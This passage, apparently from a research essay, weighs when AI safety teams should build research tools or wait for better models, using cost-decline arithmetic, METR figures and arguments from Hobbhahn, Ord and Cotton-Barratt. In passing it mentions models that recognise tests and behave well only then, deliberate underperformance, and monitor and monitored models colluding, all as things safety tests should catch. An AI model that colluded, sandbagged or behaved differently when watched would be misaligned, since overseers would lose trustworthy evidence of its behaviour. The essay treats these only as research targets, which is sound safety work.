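| Start now, always upgrade | 0 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Wait, always upgrade | 4.2 | 4.0 | 8.2 |

Compared with starting at once and upgrading, the classic plan of waiting and then not upgrading saves 0.7 months of work but delays the result by 3.5 months, which is a bad trade for almost anyone. But a team that starts late can upgrade too. It then saves 2.5 months of work for a delay of 1.7 months, which may well be worth it.

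If both teams can upgrade, however, waiting doesn't produce the result sooner, because from month 4.2 they work at the same speed and the early team has already done part of the job. The exception is a project where each upgrade forces the team to redo old work, for instance because it wrote its software around one model's quirks.

### What else the team could do

A team that starts early gives up whatever else it could have done with those 2.5 months. If its members would otherwise be idle, they may as well start. But teams usually have other projects and can choose which to do first.

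As a made-up example, suppose a team has two projects that would each take six months at today's speed. One is routine engineering, which AI makes twice as fast every four months, and the other is conceptual work that AI doesn't speed up at all. If the team does the engineering first, it finishes that in 4.1 months and the conceptual work at month 10.1. If it does the conceptual work first, it finishes that at month 6 and the engineering at month 7.8. The second order saves more than two months without leaving the team idle, but the engineering is finished 3.7 months later, which matters if other people need it.

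This suggests postponing a task as long as waiting another month would reduce its cost by more than having the result a month sooner is worth. If the cost is C today and halves every d months, it falls by C × (1 − 2^(−1/d)) in the next month.

In an invented example, a searchable database of alignment experiments would cost $300,000 to build today and would save its users $20,000 worth of time a month. If the cost halves every four months, it will fall by about $48,000 in the first month, which is more than the users would lose by waiting, so the team should wait. After five months the database costs about $126,000 to build and the cost is falling by only about $20,000 a month, so the team should build it then. Waiting has saved the team about $174,000 and lost its users $100,000 worth of time, for a net gain of about $74,000.

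The hard part is estimating how much it is worth to have the result in a given month, because that value can change suddenly. A test for deception may be worth little in most months but a great deal in the month before a company decides whether to release a new model. If the team misses that decision, building the test for a third of the price doesn't make up for the delay. The same applies to protective tools that must be ready before a particular danger arises.

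### How fast does the cost fall?

The answer depends heavily on d, and the available figures for AI differ by a factor of almost five. The value multiplier in METR's survey grew from 1.3 in March 2025 to 2 in March 2026. At that rate, it would double every 12 × ln 2/ln(2/1.3) = 19 months, close to the 18 months of Moore's law. The respondents expected slower growth, forecasting a multiplier of 2.5 for March 2027, which implies a doubling time of 37 months.

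Trends in the length of tasks AI can complete suggest a much shorter time. Africa gives a doubling time of about 129 days (just over four months) for the recent trend and about seven months for the long-run trend.

With a doubling time of 19 months, the cost of the database falls by only about $11,000 in the first month, so the team should build it immediately. A longer doubling time also makes waiting less useful for the 12-month project. With a doubling time of four months, starting one month later saves about 20 days of work and delays the result by 10 days. With a doubling time of 19 months, it saves 9 days and delays the result by 21.

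The two figures differ so much because they measure different things. METR's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. In a 2025 talk at the AI Engineer Code conference, METR's Joel Becker put the horizon at about 4 minutes for Claude 3 Opus and 15 minutes for o1-preview. The increase means that o1-preview could do harder tasks, not that it made anyone's research almost four times as fast. A researcher gains from it only if her work contains tasks of the right length and kind, and if instructing the model and checking its work take less time than doing those tasks herself. The survey covers everything people do at work, including meetings and thinking, so its multiplier grows more slowly. It also relies on people's guesses about their own productivity, which have been badly wrong before.

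The survey figure is probably the better guide to how fast most real projects will get easier as a whole. Neither figure works well for a single well-specified piece, because its cost stays about the same until agents can do it reliably, then drops sharply. A team should therefore look at the average fall over the whole wait, not just at next month. If a piece of software would cost $40,000 now and agents will probably write it for almost nothing in nine months, waiting saves about $4,400 a month on average, even if the price doesn't change for the first eight.

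But forecasts of when the drop will come are uncertain. Africa started from a horizon of 14.5 hours in March 2026, which he thought was probably too high. Over a year, doubling every seven months would raise it to about 48 hours, doubling every 129 days to about 103, and doubling every 90 days, the rate in his aggressive scenario, to about 241. A task that takes a person three weeks would be well beyond a 48-hour horizon but comfortably within a 241-hour one.

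Progress could also slow or stop. *Simulations* (2012), which repeats the waiting calculation for scientists who simulate physical systems, warns that Moore's law is only an extrapolation and will eventually fail. If AI tools stopped improving tomorrow, the team that started its 12-month project at once would finish at month 12, and the team that waited would finish at month 16.2. This is a reason to wait for short periods and reconsider after every new model, instead of putting a project off until 2028.

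### What later models make nearly worthless

The clearest candidate for waiting is software that works around one particular model's weaknesses. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks too early as it neared the limit on how much text it could handle, so its engineers added resets to the software around the model. Anthropic uses this to show how assumptions about what a model can't do go stale, in this case with the next model run on the same software, Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) advises developers to keep asking what they can remove as models improve.

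Even a lot of effort on such software may bring little improvement. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared Anthropic's and OpenAI's commercial coding agents with METR's own default software. One of METR's set-ups is a simple loop where the model takes an action, receives the result and repeats. Neither commercial agent seemed to do better on METR's tasks, at least with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. A small safety team that spends six months building a general research agent is therefore taking a considerable risk.

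Software built for one specific job has a better record, as Google's paper checker and the more elaborate forecasting bots show. It can help a lot until the model changes, but its builders should expect to throw much of it away after that.

Routine engineering also loses value quickly. Africa thinks funders should basically stop paying for people who mainly carry out well-specified technical work, and should pay for senior researchers and shared research infrastructure instead. Some of that infrastructure is itself routine engineering, but a team gains from having it this year because every project can use it. The team gains much less from running one particular experiment this year if next year's agents could run it in an afternoon.

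Mollick has experienced this kind of loss himself. He had spent years building games that teach business skills. One of them took a team through the steps of inventing a product and usually produced a dozen or more good ideas in an hour. With GPT-4, he built a replacement that listed a few dozen ideas in a couple of minutes, without a team. He had also worked on toolkits that made such games easier to build, and found that prompts could now do a great deal of what the toolkits were for. He says he could have waited, but that he couldn't have built the AI versions without building the games first.

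### What keeps more of its value

In *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, Hobbhahn lists things that might take a long time no matter how good AI gets. Others have added to the list. Each item deserves some suspicion, because almost anyone can find a reason why their own work won't become obsolete.

**Physical security.** Hobbhahn expects individual improvements to hardware and buildings to take months or years. If a company needs three months to plan a secure building for its servers and fifteen to construct it, the project would still take fifteen months even if AI made the planning instantaneous. His claim about the schedule seems solid. But the building could turn out to be wrong for the company if it later needs different machines or faces a different kind of attacker, so the early money should go to parts that nearly any plan would need.

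**Organisational habits.** Hobbhahn thinks it typically takes months or years to change how an organisation behaves, and he has in mind a change from the habits of a start-up to something closer to those of a military. There is some evidence for a more modest version of this claim. When the number of code changes Anthropic merged each day grew more than tenfold, the system that tracks them became its biggest development bottleneck. Replacing it took five months, even though few organisations have better access to AI coding agents. But that is months rather than years, and habits that fit one tool stop being useful when the tool is replaced. A rule that a named person signs off on every safety claim will probably outlast several models, unlike a carefully written guide to prompting this year's model.

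**Agreements about computing power.** A safety method that involves large training runs needs computing power exactly when everyone else in the company wants it, and Hobbhahn expects that getting it will take a lot of internal preparation. An early agreement helps only if people honour it, and OpenAI's disputed superalignment pledge is not an encouraging precedent. I think this work is worth starting early, but that a team can't finish it early and rely on the result.

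**Records of failed experiments.** The value of recording a failed experiment depends on how hard it would be to repeat. If a training run took half an hour, a later agent can simply run it again, and the record is worth almost nothing. If it took three months or involved human participants, the record may save a lot of work. It also helps to record why people gave up on an idea, since they forget their reasons and more computing won't recover them. Data about slow processes are the hardest to replace. In a comment on *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research*, a reader notes that most research on ageing consists of collecting such data, and that AI will be able to do more with it the more years people have already recorded. The alignment equivalent might be a log of how a company's models and its staff's trust in them changed over several years, which nobody could collect afterwards.

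**Evaluation sets** are the weakest item on the list in one respect, because they become less useful as models improve. METR's time-horizon tasks are among the most careful in the field, but in the comments on *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, someone replying from METR's side accepted that Claude Opus 4.6's true horizon was beyond what METR could accurately measure. Anthropic has had the same problem with a test for performance engineering applicants, which Claude kept beating through three versions.

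But replacing such a test is slow. According to another comment on the same post, one set of tasks has taken several researcher-years and is still incomplete, partly because skilled people have to do the long tasks first to establish how long they take. So a good evaluation set gives a lead while it remains useful. Sets that measure whether a model behaves well may last longer than sets that measure what it can do, since a more capable model doesn't automatically become more honest. But it may become better at recognising the test, which would make a high score weak evidence of good behaviour.

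**Some safety work has to come before other work.** Hobbhahn gives two examples. A model that can tell when it is being tested may behave well only during the test, so researchers need ways to measure or reduce this awareness before they can trust the results of alignment tests. If a company wants one model to monitor another, it first needs tests that show whether the two would collude. Safety arguments often depend on a chain of assumptions, and he suggests automating the work on the earliest ones first.

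Doing the earlier work now makes sense if people will do the later work soon. If they will wait for better models anyway, those models might do both, in the right order and in less time. Early work is therefore valuable mainly when something already depends on it. The collusion tests easily meet this condition, because companies already use models to monitor other models.

### A head start with every model

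Hobbhahn expects later AI to supersede almost all of today's preparation. He calls such work "bitter-lessoned", after Rich Sutton's "bitter lesson" that general methods with more computing power keep beating methods that rely on human ingenuity. He still wants safety researchers to be ready for each new model on the day it appears, because if they miss a generation, they lose the safety work that model would have done, and the next model is less safe.

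He describes what this would look like for a monitor. Before the new model comes out, the team prepares tests for collusion, serious misalignment and deliberate underperformance, and an automated procedure for attacking the system. When the model arrives, the team runs the tests, then immediately plugs the model into the procedure. The individual parts will go out of date, but the team benefits from them each time.

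A rough calculation shows when a team should build a pipeline for adopting new models. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a new model comes out every four months and makes a researcher 25% more productive than the last one did. A team without a pipeline needs two months to get the model working in its projects, and a team with a good one needs two weeks. For ten researchers, having the new model a month and a half earlier is worth 10 × 1.5 × 0.25 = 3.75 months of one person's work. If one engineer can build the pipeline in less time than that, it saves more work than it took with the first model alone, even if the second model makes it useless. For a team of two, the pipeline saves only about three weeks of work per model, so they should probably wait or borrow another team's.

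A commenter on Hobbhahn's post argued that outside organisations were held back less by the models than by the lack of infrastructure to use them, which could take more than two years to set up. He took this as a reason to start immediately. If the work would take 24 months at today's speed and the team can use better tools as they appear, the formula above gives about 9 months with a doubling time of four months, and 17 months with a doubling time of 19 months. Either is long enough to be a good reason to start, provided that people can use the first pieces within a few months. If a project delivers nothing until the end, later models might well have made it unnecessary by then.

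There is also a strong case for waiting. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* starts from a view sometimes expressed in the field, that most of the relevant safety work will happen in a short, intense period once AI is very capable, and that work done now is marginal. Forethought wants far more people to build AI tools, but it also says that when people can realistically wait and get something done easily later, they can spend the time on something else. According to Mollick, Sam Altman similarly told entrepreneurs that building around GPT-4's limitations would be a mistake because GPT-5 would fix most of them.

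I think the two sides disagree less than they seem to. Altman's advice is about workarounds for a model's weaknesses, while Hobbhahn wants tests and procedures that work with any model. They do disagree about other safety research, such as an ordinary interpretability experiment that agents could run next year. Hobbhahn's argument supports doing that experiment now only if the result will help make the next model safer. If it won't, the rule for postponing applies, and the researchers should do something else first.

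*Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* defends theory that would take humans decades to finish, which looks especially hopeless by this reasoning. Even an unfinished theory gives people something specific to ask a later AI to develop. Without it, they have to rely on the AI's judgement about what is worth pursuing. Commenters raise good objections. One agrees that a half-finished paper is better than nothing, but guesses that short timelines still cut the value of such work by a factor of ten, and worries that a mistaken theory could lead later AI in the wrong direction. Another points out that AI will pursue a line of research only if whoever controls the computing power takes it seriously, and suggests postponing engineering-heavy projects until engineering costs less. The point about engineering costs is right. A short, clear statement of the problem probably provides most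 of the benefit, and a researcher can write one in weeks.

### What people learn by starting early

Work can also be worth doing early because people learn from it. Forethought argues that using AI before it seems useful enough helps people learn how to automate their work. They find out which of their tasks come up often enough to be worth automating, which have clear inputs and outputs, and which current models can do. They can then write better documentation and collect examples of good work. Mollick calls leaving everything to a future AI a learning trap, because people who do so never learn enough to use it well.

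How much this matters depends on how human knowledge and AI labour combine. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* describes two simple models. In the additive model, humans and AI each do part of the research, and only the total counts. In the multiplicative model, humans mostly direct and judge the AI's work, so better human understanding makes all of it more useful. Suppose a research group would produce 10 units of work in the coming year, and AI will later produce 1,000. In the additive model, the group's year contributes 1% more. If the year instead makes the group 10% better at directing the AI, it contributes another 100 units. Nobody has measured that 10%, and it could easily be 1%, which would add 10 units, the same as doing the research.

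A reply to the post doubts that human supervisors will be the bottleneck for long. It argues that methods for overseeing AI are a better investment than expertise in a favourite problem, because they let people use more powerful models safely on every problem. The reply also recommends working on problems that are hard to speed up now but could become easy to speed up after a few years of work. That fits the automated alignment experiments, which suggest building good tests first. But somebody has to know a problem well to tell whether a test for it is any good, so expertise and oversight aren't really alternatives.

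There is little evidence on how much people improve at using AI with practice. In METR's survey, people who had used AI for longer reported larger gains. This may be because they had learned to use it well, or because people whose work suits AI took it up sooner and stuck with it. Neither METR nor the respondents could tell whether the gains were real. A team could get better evidence by giving experienced and inexperienced users a newly released model and the same tasks, then comparing their finished work after a week and after a month. If the newcomers catch up within the month, there's little reason to build anything just for practice.

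Even if experience does help, a team can get it without a large project. Mollick thought that people needed at least ten hours of real work with the best current model to judge what AI could do. For a safety team, that might mean giving each new model two or three tasks the team has postponed, checking the results carefully and writing down where the model failed. This takes a few days every few months and also shows the team when a postponed task has become easy enough to do.

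## How should effort be divided between capacity-building and direct research?

Building a tool now takes people away from research. As an invented example, suppose a team of ten has 24 months to study how models deceive their monitors, and two members spend the first six months building a tool. The team loses 12 person-months of research. All ten then use the tool for the remaining 18 months, or 180 person-months, so it has to raise their output by 12/180, or 6.7% (an uplift of about 1.07), to make up for the lost research.

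If a new general model provides the same gain four months after the tool is ready, the tool has only 40 person-months in which to pay for itself, and the uplift must be 1.3. In general,

U = 1 + C/(N × L)

where C is the tool's cost in person-months, N is the number of people who use it, and L is the number of months before something equally good arrives anyway.

| What happens after the six months | Uplift needed |
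|---|---|
| The gain lasts 18 months | 1.07 |
| A general model matches it after 4 months | 1.30 |
| Either of these, with equal probability | 1.11 |
| It lasts 18 months, but only five people use the tool | 1.13 |
| It lasts 18 months, but upkeep takes half of one person's time | 1.12 |
| A general model matches it after 4 months, but ten such teams share the tool | 1.03 |

Most of these figures look achievable, but they are too small for the team to notice. People judge their own speed-up so badly that asking the ten researchers won't show whether the tool has saved more time than it took to build. Sharing the tool with other teams helps more than anything else in the table.

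The team also has to build a tool before it can benefit from it. If a company decides in month 8 whether to release a model, even a tool with an uplift of 1.3 will have made up for only 6 of the 12 person-months spent building it, so the team will know less at that point than if it had built nothing.

### Ord's case for building capacity first

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord considered the same trade-off for everyone who works on existential risk. He described one effect that makes work more valuable later and four that make it more valuable early.

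He calls the first effect nearsightedness. Someone might spend a decade making self-improving AI safer, then learn that another risk mattered more, that policy would have helped more, or that mainstream researchers were going to do the work anyway. Waiting would have helped them choose what to work on. A tool built for one line of research could prove misdirected in the same way. Software that labels the features of sparse autoencoders is of little use if researchers abandon sparse autoencoders, while a program that searches experiment logs would still be useful.

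Ord thinks general-purpose resources, such as money and political influence, are least affected by nearsightedness because people can use them for whatever turns out to matter. Favoring flexibility in AI tools, however, conflicts with the need to limit spillover, because the most flexible tool is a general research agent. A good compromise may be a tool that many safety projects need but few commercial ones do, such as one that checks whether a model can detect that it's being tested.

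Course setting means checking whether an effort is going in the right direction and changing it if not. It is more useful the earlier it happens. If a two-week trial shows that a planned tool would save nobody any time, the team in the example keeps most of its 12 person-months, but by month 7 the same trial would be too late to save any of them.

Ord uses "self-improvement" to mean things like education or better organisation. He includes only lasting improvements that need little upkeep. Many AI tools don't meet that condition because somebody has to repair them whenever the model changes. A researcher's skill at spotting a bad experiment meets it more easily.

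The next effect is growth, where work now produces more labour later. Ord's main example is movement building, in which people recruit others to a cause and some of those recruits bring in more. He thought an early hour of this could well produce a hundred later hours, although growing too fast might change a movement's values or make it collapse. A tool can produce growth if it lets newcomers do useful research, or if its users generate data that improve the next version. This growth levels off once everyone who could use the tool has it.

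The last effect is serial depth, which means that some research has to happen in order, just as builders have to finish the ninth floor of a skyscraper before they start the tenth. For example, an automated search for a training method needs a test to optimise, and people have to check the test before they can trust the search. Ord was least certain about this effect. The examples he knew from business took a couple of years at most, so it didn't seem to require starting decades ahead.

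He concluded that people should put more of their early effort into course setting, self-improvement and growth, and leave most direct work until later. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of what it would be worth later, and that work on growth or direction could be worth ten times as much. He didn't derive either number from data, and he asked for quantitative models to check his reasoning.

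### If there are only a few years left

Ord assumed that the field had decades. He cited a survey of 174 experts whose median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040, then 26 years away. Ord's *Broad Timelines*, from March 2026, gives his own median for transformative AI as 2038. By this he means AI that could take over the world if misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. The two milestones differ slightly, but the median date has hardly moved while the time left has fallen by more than half. His 80% interval runs from three years to a hundred.

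Growth loses the most value when the period is shorter. A movement that grows by 20% a year (an invented rate) becomes 95 times as large in 25 years, which is close to Ord's hundredfold return, but only 1.7 times as large in three. Money that doubles in 25 years grows by 9% in three. Course setting loses much less because a trial takes only weeks. Self-improvement is still worthwhile if it saves time within months. Serial depth matters more, since a chain of steps that takes two years would use up most of a three-year period.

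Nearsightedness has also become less of a problem. In 2014 nobody knew what kind of system would need aligning, whereas researchers can now experiment on models that may resemble it. But if powerful AI arrives in 2035, it may work quite differently from today's models. Ord points out that transformers and large language models didn't exist nine years before he wrote.

Ord thinks some slow projects are still worth pursuing. He considered writing another book, which would take about five years to have a real impact. He gives transformative AI about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within that time, so the book keeps roughly 80% of the value it would otherwise have. He guesses that a person whose best option takes 5 to 10 years to produce results should still choose it about half the time. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), Ord accepts that a five-year project might even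 lose half its expected value, but thinks this matters little if the project would otherwise have 10 or 100 times the impact of the alternative.

That is a good defence of founding a research field or a major institution, but a weak one for building an ordinary tool that raises output by 20% or 30%, because such a tool's advantage is far less than tenfold. Ord's examples are also large successes that had a decade or more to grow. He co-founded Giving What We Can in 2009, and more than 10,000 people have since joined it. AI governance grew from an idea few people understood ten years ago into a field with hundreds of practitioners. A fair test would also include the organisations that failed.

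Ord also gives a reason for doing direct work. He expects AI safety and governance to be more neglected now than later, so an extra researcher adds more today. He thinks this sometimes outweighs the chance that the work will come too late.

### Why research may have to come first

A reader who replied to Ord in 2014 argued that a movement needs something to build around, and that interesting research attracts people who want to do research, while talking about it attracts people who like to talk. The reader also thought that concrete work teaches things planning can't, and compared it to how software developers try something, see how it works and decide what to do next.

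This applies strongly to tools. Someone who has never tested a monitor might build a program that designs monitors faster. The researcher whose code may have cut off her transcripts would probably ask for a program that warns her when a transcript is incomplete.

Ord partly anticipated this. He accepted that early research might be needed to find out whether a risk is credible, win academic respect or help raise funds. But he counted these benefits as course setting or growth, so early research that helps later work supports his view by definition. That makes his division hard to apply to real projects. For example, the automated alignment experiments produced both new training methods, which count as direct work, and code that other teams can reuse, which counts as capacity-building.

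The same reader gave two further reasons. The first is that a movement may disband or its members may lose interest, so it can be good to use people's efforts while they are available. The second is that an excellent AI researcher should probably do AI research even if the field needs more organisers. Suppose Ana could do research worth 10 units this year or build a tool worth 8, while Ben could do research worth 3 or build a tool worth 6. Ana is better at both jobs, but the team produces 16 units if she does the research and Ben builds the tool, and only 11 if they swap.

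In January 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum featured the essay again, and its editor asked whether the community should have invested more in its own growth over the previous decade, at the expense of research. One commenter thought the community still lacked the talent and power needed for big problems, and that other projects had repeatedly taken people and money from efforts that were helping it grow. Another said their answer mostly reflected a belief that people who expect powerful AI soon have too much influence on the discussion. Both commenters gave impressions and didn't estimate what research the community would have lost. We also can't infer much about the next three years from this question, because growth that began in 2016 had ten years to produce results.

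### Why an uncertain deadline favours a mix

Owen Cotton-Barratt, who later co-wrote Forethought's proposal for AI tools, raised a point that Ord's essay had left out. Only people working now can help if powerful AI arrives early, whereas many people will have had time to work on its dangers if it arrives late. In *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), he argued that this favours more direct work now than Ord had suggested, even if an early arrival is fairly unlikely.

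His model assumes that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, each doubling of the total work adds about the same chance of solving it. The value of one more unit of work is then proportional to 1/r, where r is all the work the problem will receive before the deadline. He compares safety work for AI that arrives within 20 years (S) with work for AI that arrives 20 to 70 years from now (L):

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

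Here v is the value of extra work, p is the probability of each scenario, and n is how relevant today's work will be. Guesses from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute gave median ratios of 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. Extra work on the early scenario was therefore about three times as valuable, even though that scenario was much less likely.

In Cotton-Barratt's second model, work done today attracts more work in future, and the effort on each problem grows exponentially. The value of extra work then depends on how much work each problem has already received. By the median guess, the late problem had received three times as much as the early one, so the ratio becomes 0.22 × 3 = 0.66. This makes extra work on the late scenario about 1.5 times as valuable as extra work on the early one. Direct research resembles the first model and capacity-building the second,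 and he expected the truth to lie between them.

The inputs are very weak. Only five to eight people gave each estimate, and the first model's answer ranges from 0.12 to 153 when all the lowest or all the highest guesses are combined. The structure is more useful than the numbers because it shows how a funder can reason without knowing the date.

Suppose a funder supports 30 people, and the deadline for useful safety work is either two years away or ten. (These numbers are invented too.) Other people will do 10 units of direct work before the early deadline and 100 before the late one. Each of the 30 can either add one unit of direct work before the early deadline or build capacity that adds five units before the late one. Assume for now that the direct work is out of date by the late deadline. If x people do direct work and p is the chance of the early deadline, the funder should choose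 x to maximise

p × ln(10 + x) + (1 − p) × ln(100 + 5 × (30 − x))

| Chance of the early deadline | People on direct work | People building capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 30 |
| 25% | 5 | 25 |
| 50% | 20 | 10 |
| 75% | 30 | 0 |

A mix of capacity-building and direct research is best if the chance of the early deadline is between one in six and two in three. People whose estimates differ within that range can therefore agree that both should be funded, even if they disagree about the shares.

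A commenter on *Broad Timelines* thinks most people should focus on short timelines, partly because work aimed at an early deadline usually stays useful if the deadline is late, while the reverse is less true. The commenter puts the chance of fully automated AI research and development within five years at 50%. If each unit of direct work also counted fully towards the late deadline, the best number of people on direct work in the 25% row would rise from 5 to 8.

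Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) separates how likely a timeline is from how much people could achieve if it were correct, and argues that short timelines don't clearly let people achieve more. Forethought calls the note rough and says it is less confident than usual in the conclusions.

Saving money also builds capacity, since it can pay for research later. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, modelled how quickly funders should spend their capital on technical research and on influence over AI development. They found that if making AI safe is moderately difficult, the best rate for the rest of the decade was about 30% of capital a year with a median AGI arrival date of 2030, about 12% with 2040 and 10% with 2050. They estimated actual spending at no more than 3%. The inputs were their own guesses, and the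 model treats all funders as one, but shorter timelines favour faster spending in all of its main scenarios.

People disagree about whether the field now focuses too much on AI arriving early or on it arriving late. Ord thinks governments do too little to prepare for early arrival, while people who already work on AI risk may do too little to prepare for late arrival. Another commenter replied that research on problems other than alignment almost never asks how anyone would solve them if AI came soon. Ord admits that it's hard to know what everyone is working on. A funder who controls a small part of the money should find out what others are funding before copying any recommended split.

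### Should 30% of the field build AI tools?

Forethought's answer in March 2025 was specific: perhaps 30% of the field immediately, and possibly more than half later.

Forethought expects AI to do a growing share of important work, probably a clear majority at some point. Someone who improves how that labour is used could therefore have more effect than someone who does a piece of research alone. Forethought also thinks the area is under-explored relative to its importance, and that joining a field early has advantages. It sees more room than in politics for people to work in parallel instead of competing over a few levers, and thinks governments may respond too slowly if AI advances quickly. But its case depended on expected progress in automation, since in early 2025 it saw some returns to automation but no obviously huge ones.

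Having 30% of the field build tools would require large gains, by arithmetic like that in the break-even example. If a share f of the field always builds tools and the rest do research, the tools must multiply the researchers' output by 1/(1 − f) just to keep total research constant. That multiplier is 1.05 if 5% build tools, 1.43 if 30% do, and 2 if half do. Only gains that commercial products wouldn't have provided count. The technical workers in METR's survey put the value of all their AI use at a multiplier of 1.4 to 2, so with 30% building, the tools would have to add a further gain about as large as the low end of that range.

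A temporary push is easier to justify. If 30% of the field built tools for one year and everyone used them for the next three, an uplift of 1.1 would be enough. But few tools are likely to stay ahead of the market for three years.

Besides people who build research tools, Forethought's 30% includes those who prepare an institution to adopt AI, learn to use the latest systems, or develop expertise in a subject that will be worth automating. Many of the tools Forethought wants are safeguards rather than research tools, so the arithmetic applies to only part of the recommendation.

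The commenter who expected companies to build most forecasting and negotiation tools put the right share closer to 5%. That seems more realistic for research tools while so few projects have shown a lasting gain. The share should rise if trials show that a tool helps many teams, or if agents begin to do most safety research and the quality of their instructions and tests limits the results. Teams working in parallel can also duplicate each other's work, and thirty teams that each build the same research agent add little more than one team would.

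### Can an independent organisation automate safety research?

AI companies have unreleased models, access to those models' internals and far more computing power than anyone else. Their safety teams are best placed to fit each new model into safety work, to argue for a share of the company's computing power, and to try methods in a production training system, as Wen and colleagues did with Claude Sonnet 4. But capabilities researchers at the same company can easily borrow the teams' internal tools, and other organisations may never see them.

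Commenters on Hobbhahn's proposal debated whether a separate organisation should automate safety research. One thought this work differed from evaluations and interpretability, where independent groups already exist, because progress depends on frontier models and a lot of computing power and tooling. People who want to do it might therefore be better off joining a company's safety team first.

A researcher who was raising money for an independent organisation disagreed. He said the companies' work on interpretability and evaluations had never been a reason to have no outside groups in those fields. An independent organisation could work with every safety group and automate research that the companies neglect, without working alongside a team that trains frontier models. Governments, funders and cloud providers could pay for the computing. He thought that outsiders got new models early enough,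 and that good software could even make their automated researchers better than the companies' own.

The last claim is doubtful, because METR found no clear advantage for commercial coding agents over its own simple software on its tasks. Good software for general research may therefore not make up for a weaker model. Delayed access and strict filters have also become bigger problems since that exchange. Money is less of an obstacle. Ten people who used AI as heavily as OpenAI's median researcher would spend about $1.5 million a year, as much as the whole computing budget in Hobbhahn's sketch of a new organisation.

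His argument about neglected research is much better. An independent group can repeat one company's experiment with another company's model. It can write tests that a company shouldn't write for itself and keep part of them secret. It can also maintain a tool that ten small teams need but none could maintain alone. The break-even table shows that sharing a tool this way can make it worth building even if it is short-lived. These jobs depend less on having the newest model, so an organisation that starts with them doesn't have to win a race against the companies.

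A company could also run an outside group's experiments on an unreleased model and return the results, while the group kept its test questions private. This would combine the company's model and computing power with the group's independence.

### What individual researchers should do

A researcher doesn't have to divide her time in the same proportions as the field. According to Wiblin, Ord wants people to specialise so that together they cover every plausible deadline without anyone having to prepare for all of them. Someone who can achieve something now should carry on with it, and someone with a rare chance to build an institution over ten years shouldn't give it up just because AI might arrive first.

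A researcher whose experiments could inform a decision this year should probably continue them, and spend an hour a week telling the tool builders what slows her down. An engineer who keeps repairing the same script for four teams has a good case for turning it into a tool. A student still learning to do research might learn more from a year of direct work than from building software for problems she hasn't yet met.

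Some of these choices will turn out badly. A tool may be obsolete within a month, or a deadline may arrive halfway through a five-year project. Ord warns against choosing a plan mainly to avoid regret, since a decision can be right given what a person knew at the time, even if she later feels like a "chump" for making it.

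## How can one choose between candidate tools?

A good way to choose a tool is to start with a research result that somebody needs, find out what is delaying it, and ask whether a tool would remove the delay. Foresight's *AI-first science*, a 2026 call for proposals from a non-profit that funds early-stage science, similarly asks applicants which important science is stuck, what is blocking it, and whether they can build something to remove the obstacle. Tool builders may be tempted to start instead with something the newest model does well and then look for researchers who might want it.

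### Working back from a result

Suppose a company has to decide whether it can trust a monitor to catch sabotage in tasks that take an agent two days. The safety team needs six weeks to agree on what counts as sabotage, then two weeks to write code. Specialists then take ten weeks to label old transcripts while the team does eight weeks of new test runs. The company has its answer after 6 + 2 + 10 = 18 weeks.

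A tool that wrote the code instantly would bring the answer forward by two weeks. A tool that labelled the transcripts instantly would also save only two weeks, because the team would still have to wait for the test runs. Agreeing on a definition in three weeks instead of six would save more time than either tool, and a shared collection of borderline cases might be enough to achieve that. Amdahl's law doesn't show this because it is based on hours of work and doesn't account for which steps happen at the same time. The labelling tool would still free the specialists for ten weeks, which is valuable if another project needs them.

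The team should also check whether it needs AI at all. It might be able to shorten the test runs by booking more computing power, or the labelling by hiring two more people.

### Why builders need experience of the research

Someone who has never done the research will often be wrong about what delays it. John Wentworth, who doubted that people could outsource alignment to AI, has made this argument about weak AI tools, which, like a search engine, leave most of the important thinking to the user. He thinks they could plausibly double the rate of progress on the hardest alignment problems, and his optimistic estimate is five to ten times. But he thinks most people who plan to build them lack the right background, and suspects that many turn to tools to avoid the hard problems.

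He compares them to founders who want to sell software to laboratory biologists. If none of the founders has done much laboratory work, he guesses that their chance of building something really useful drops by a factor of ten even if they interview plenty of biologists, and by a factor of a hundred or a thousand without the interviews.

His own work shows how a builder can miss the bottleneck. He already has plenty of random ideas, so a chatbot that produces more doesn't help. A better coding assistant helps only a little, because coding an experiment takes him hours or days, while working out which experiment would be useful takes weeks or months. A theorem prover can show that a definition doesn't let him prove what he wants, but not how close he is. A builder might then train a model to suggest better definitions, but use training examples that look fine to the builder and hopelessly ad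 hoc to him. This mistake is the hardest to avoid without experience, because the builder can't see what is wrong with the examples.

Wentworth advises builders to do the research themselves until they have made some progress, or to find a co-founder who has, since an occasional adviser isn't a good substitute. He says they should then choose one person or a handful, focus on making them much more productive, and correct their first guesses quickly. In the discussion, a tool builder agreed and said he was doing this with himself as the first user. He had spent six months on alignment research, which he didn't think was enough, and planned to keep alternating between research and tools. He also imagined how someone might eventually solve alignment and worked back to the steps a tool would have to speed up.

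Another reader thought the factor of ten was too high and guessed that inexperience makes success 30–80% less likely. They pointed out that researchers rely on Google Scholar, spreadsheets and coding assistants, whose makers weren't experts in every field that uses them. That's a reasonable objection to the factor of ten, which is only a guess. But those tools are general products, and the builders of more specialised tools probably need more experience of the field.

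If Wentworth were building a tool, he would start with what strong researchers track in their heads, such as which constraints on a problem matter most. A simple version might keep those constraints on the screen and warn the researcher when a new step breaks one. A tool built this way for three people may suit only them, so the builder should try it on a fourth person before asking for money to expand it.

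### When two good rules conflict

Once a team knows what causes the delay, it has to decide which part of the work to automate. Forethought recommends tasks that are worth scaling up (not rare or one-off), self-contained with clear inputs and outputs, and within reach of AI. In *We should try to automate AI safety work asap*, Hobbhahn advises starting with the work that other safety work depends on.

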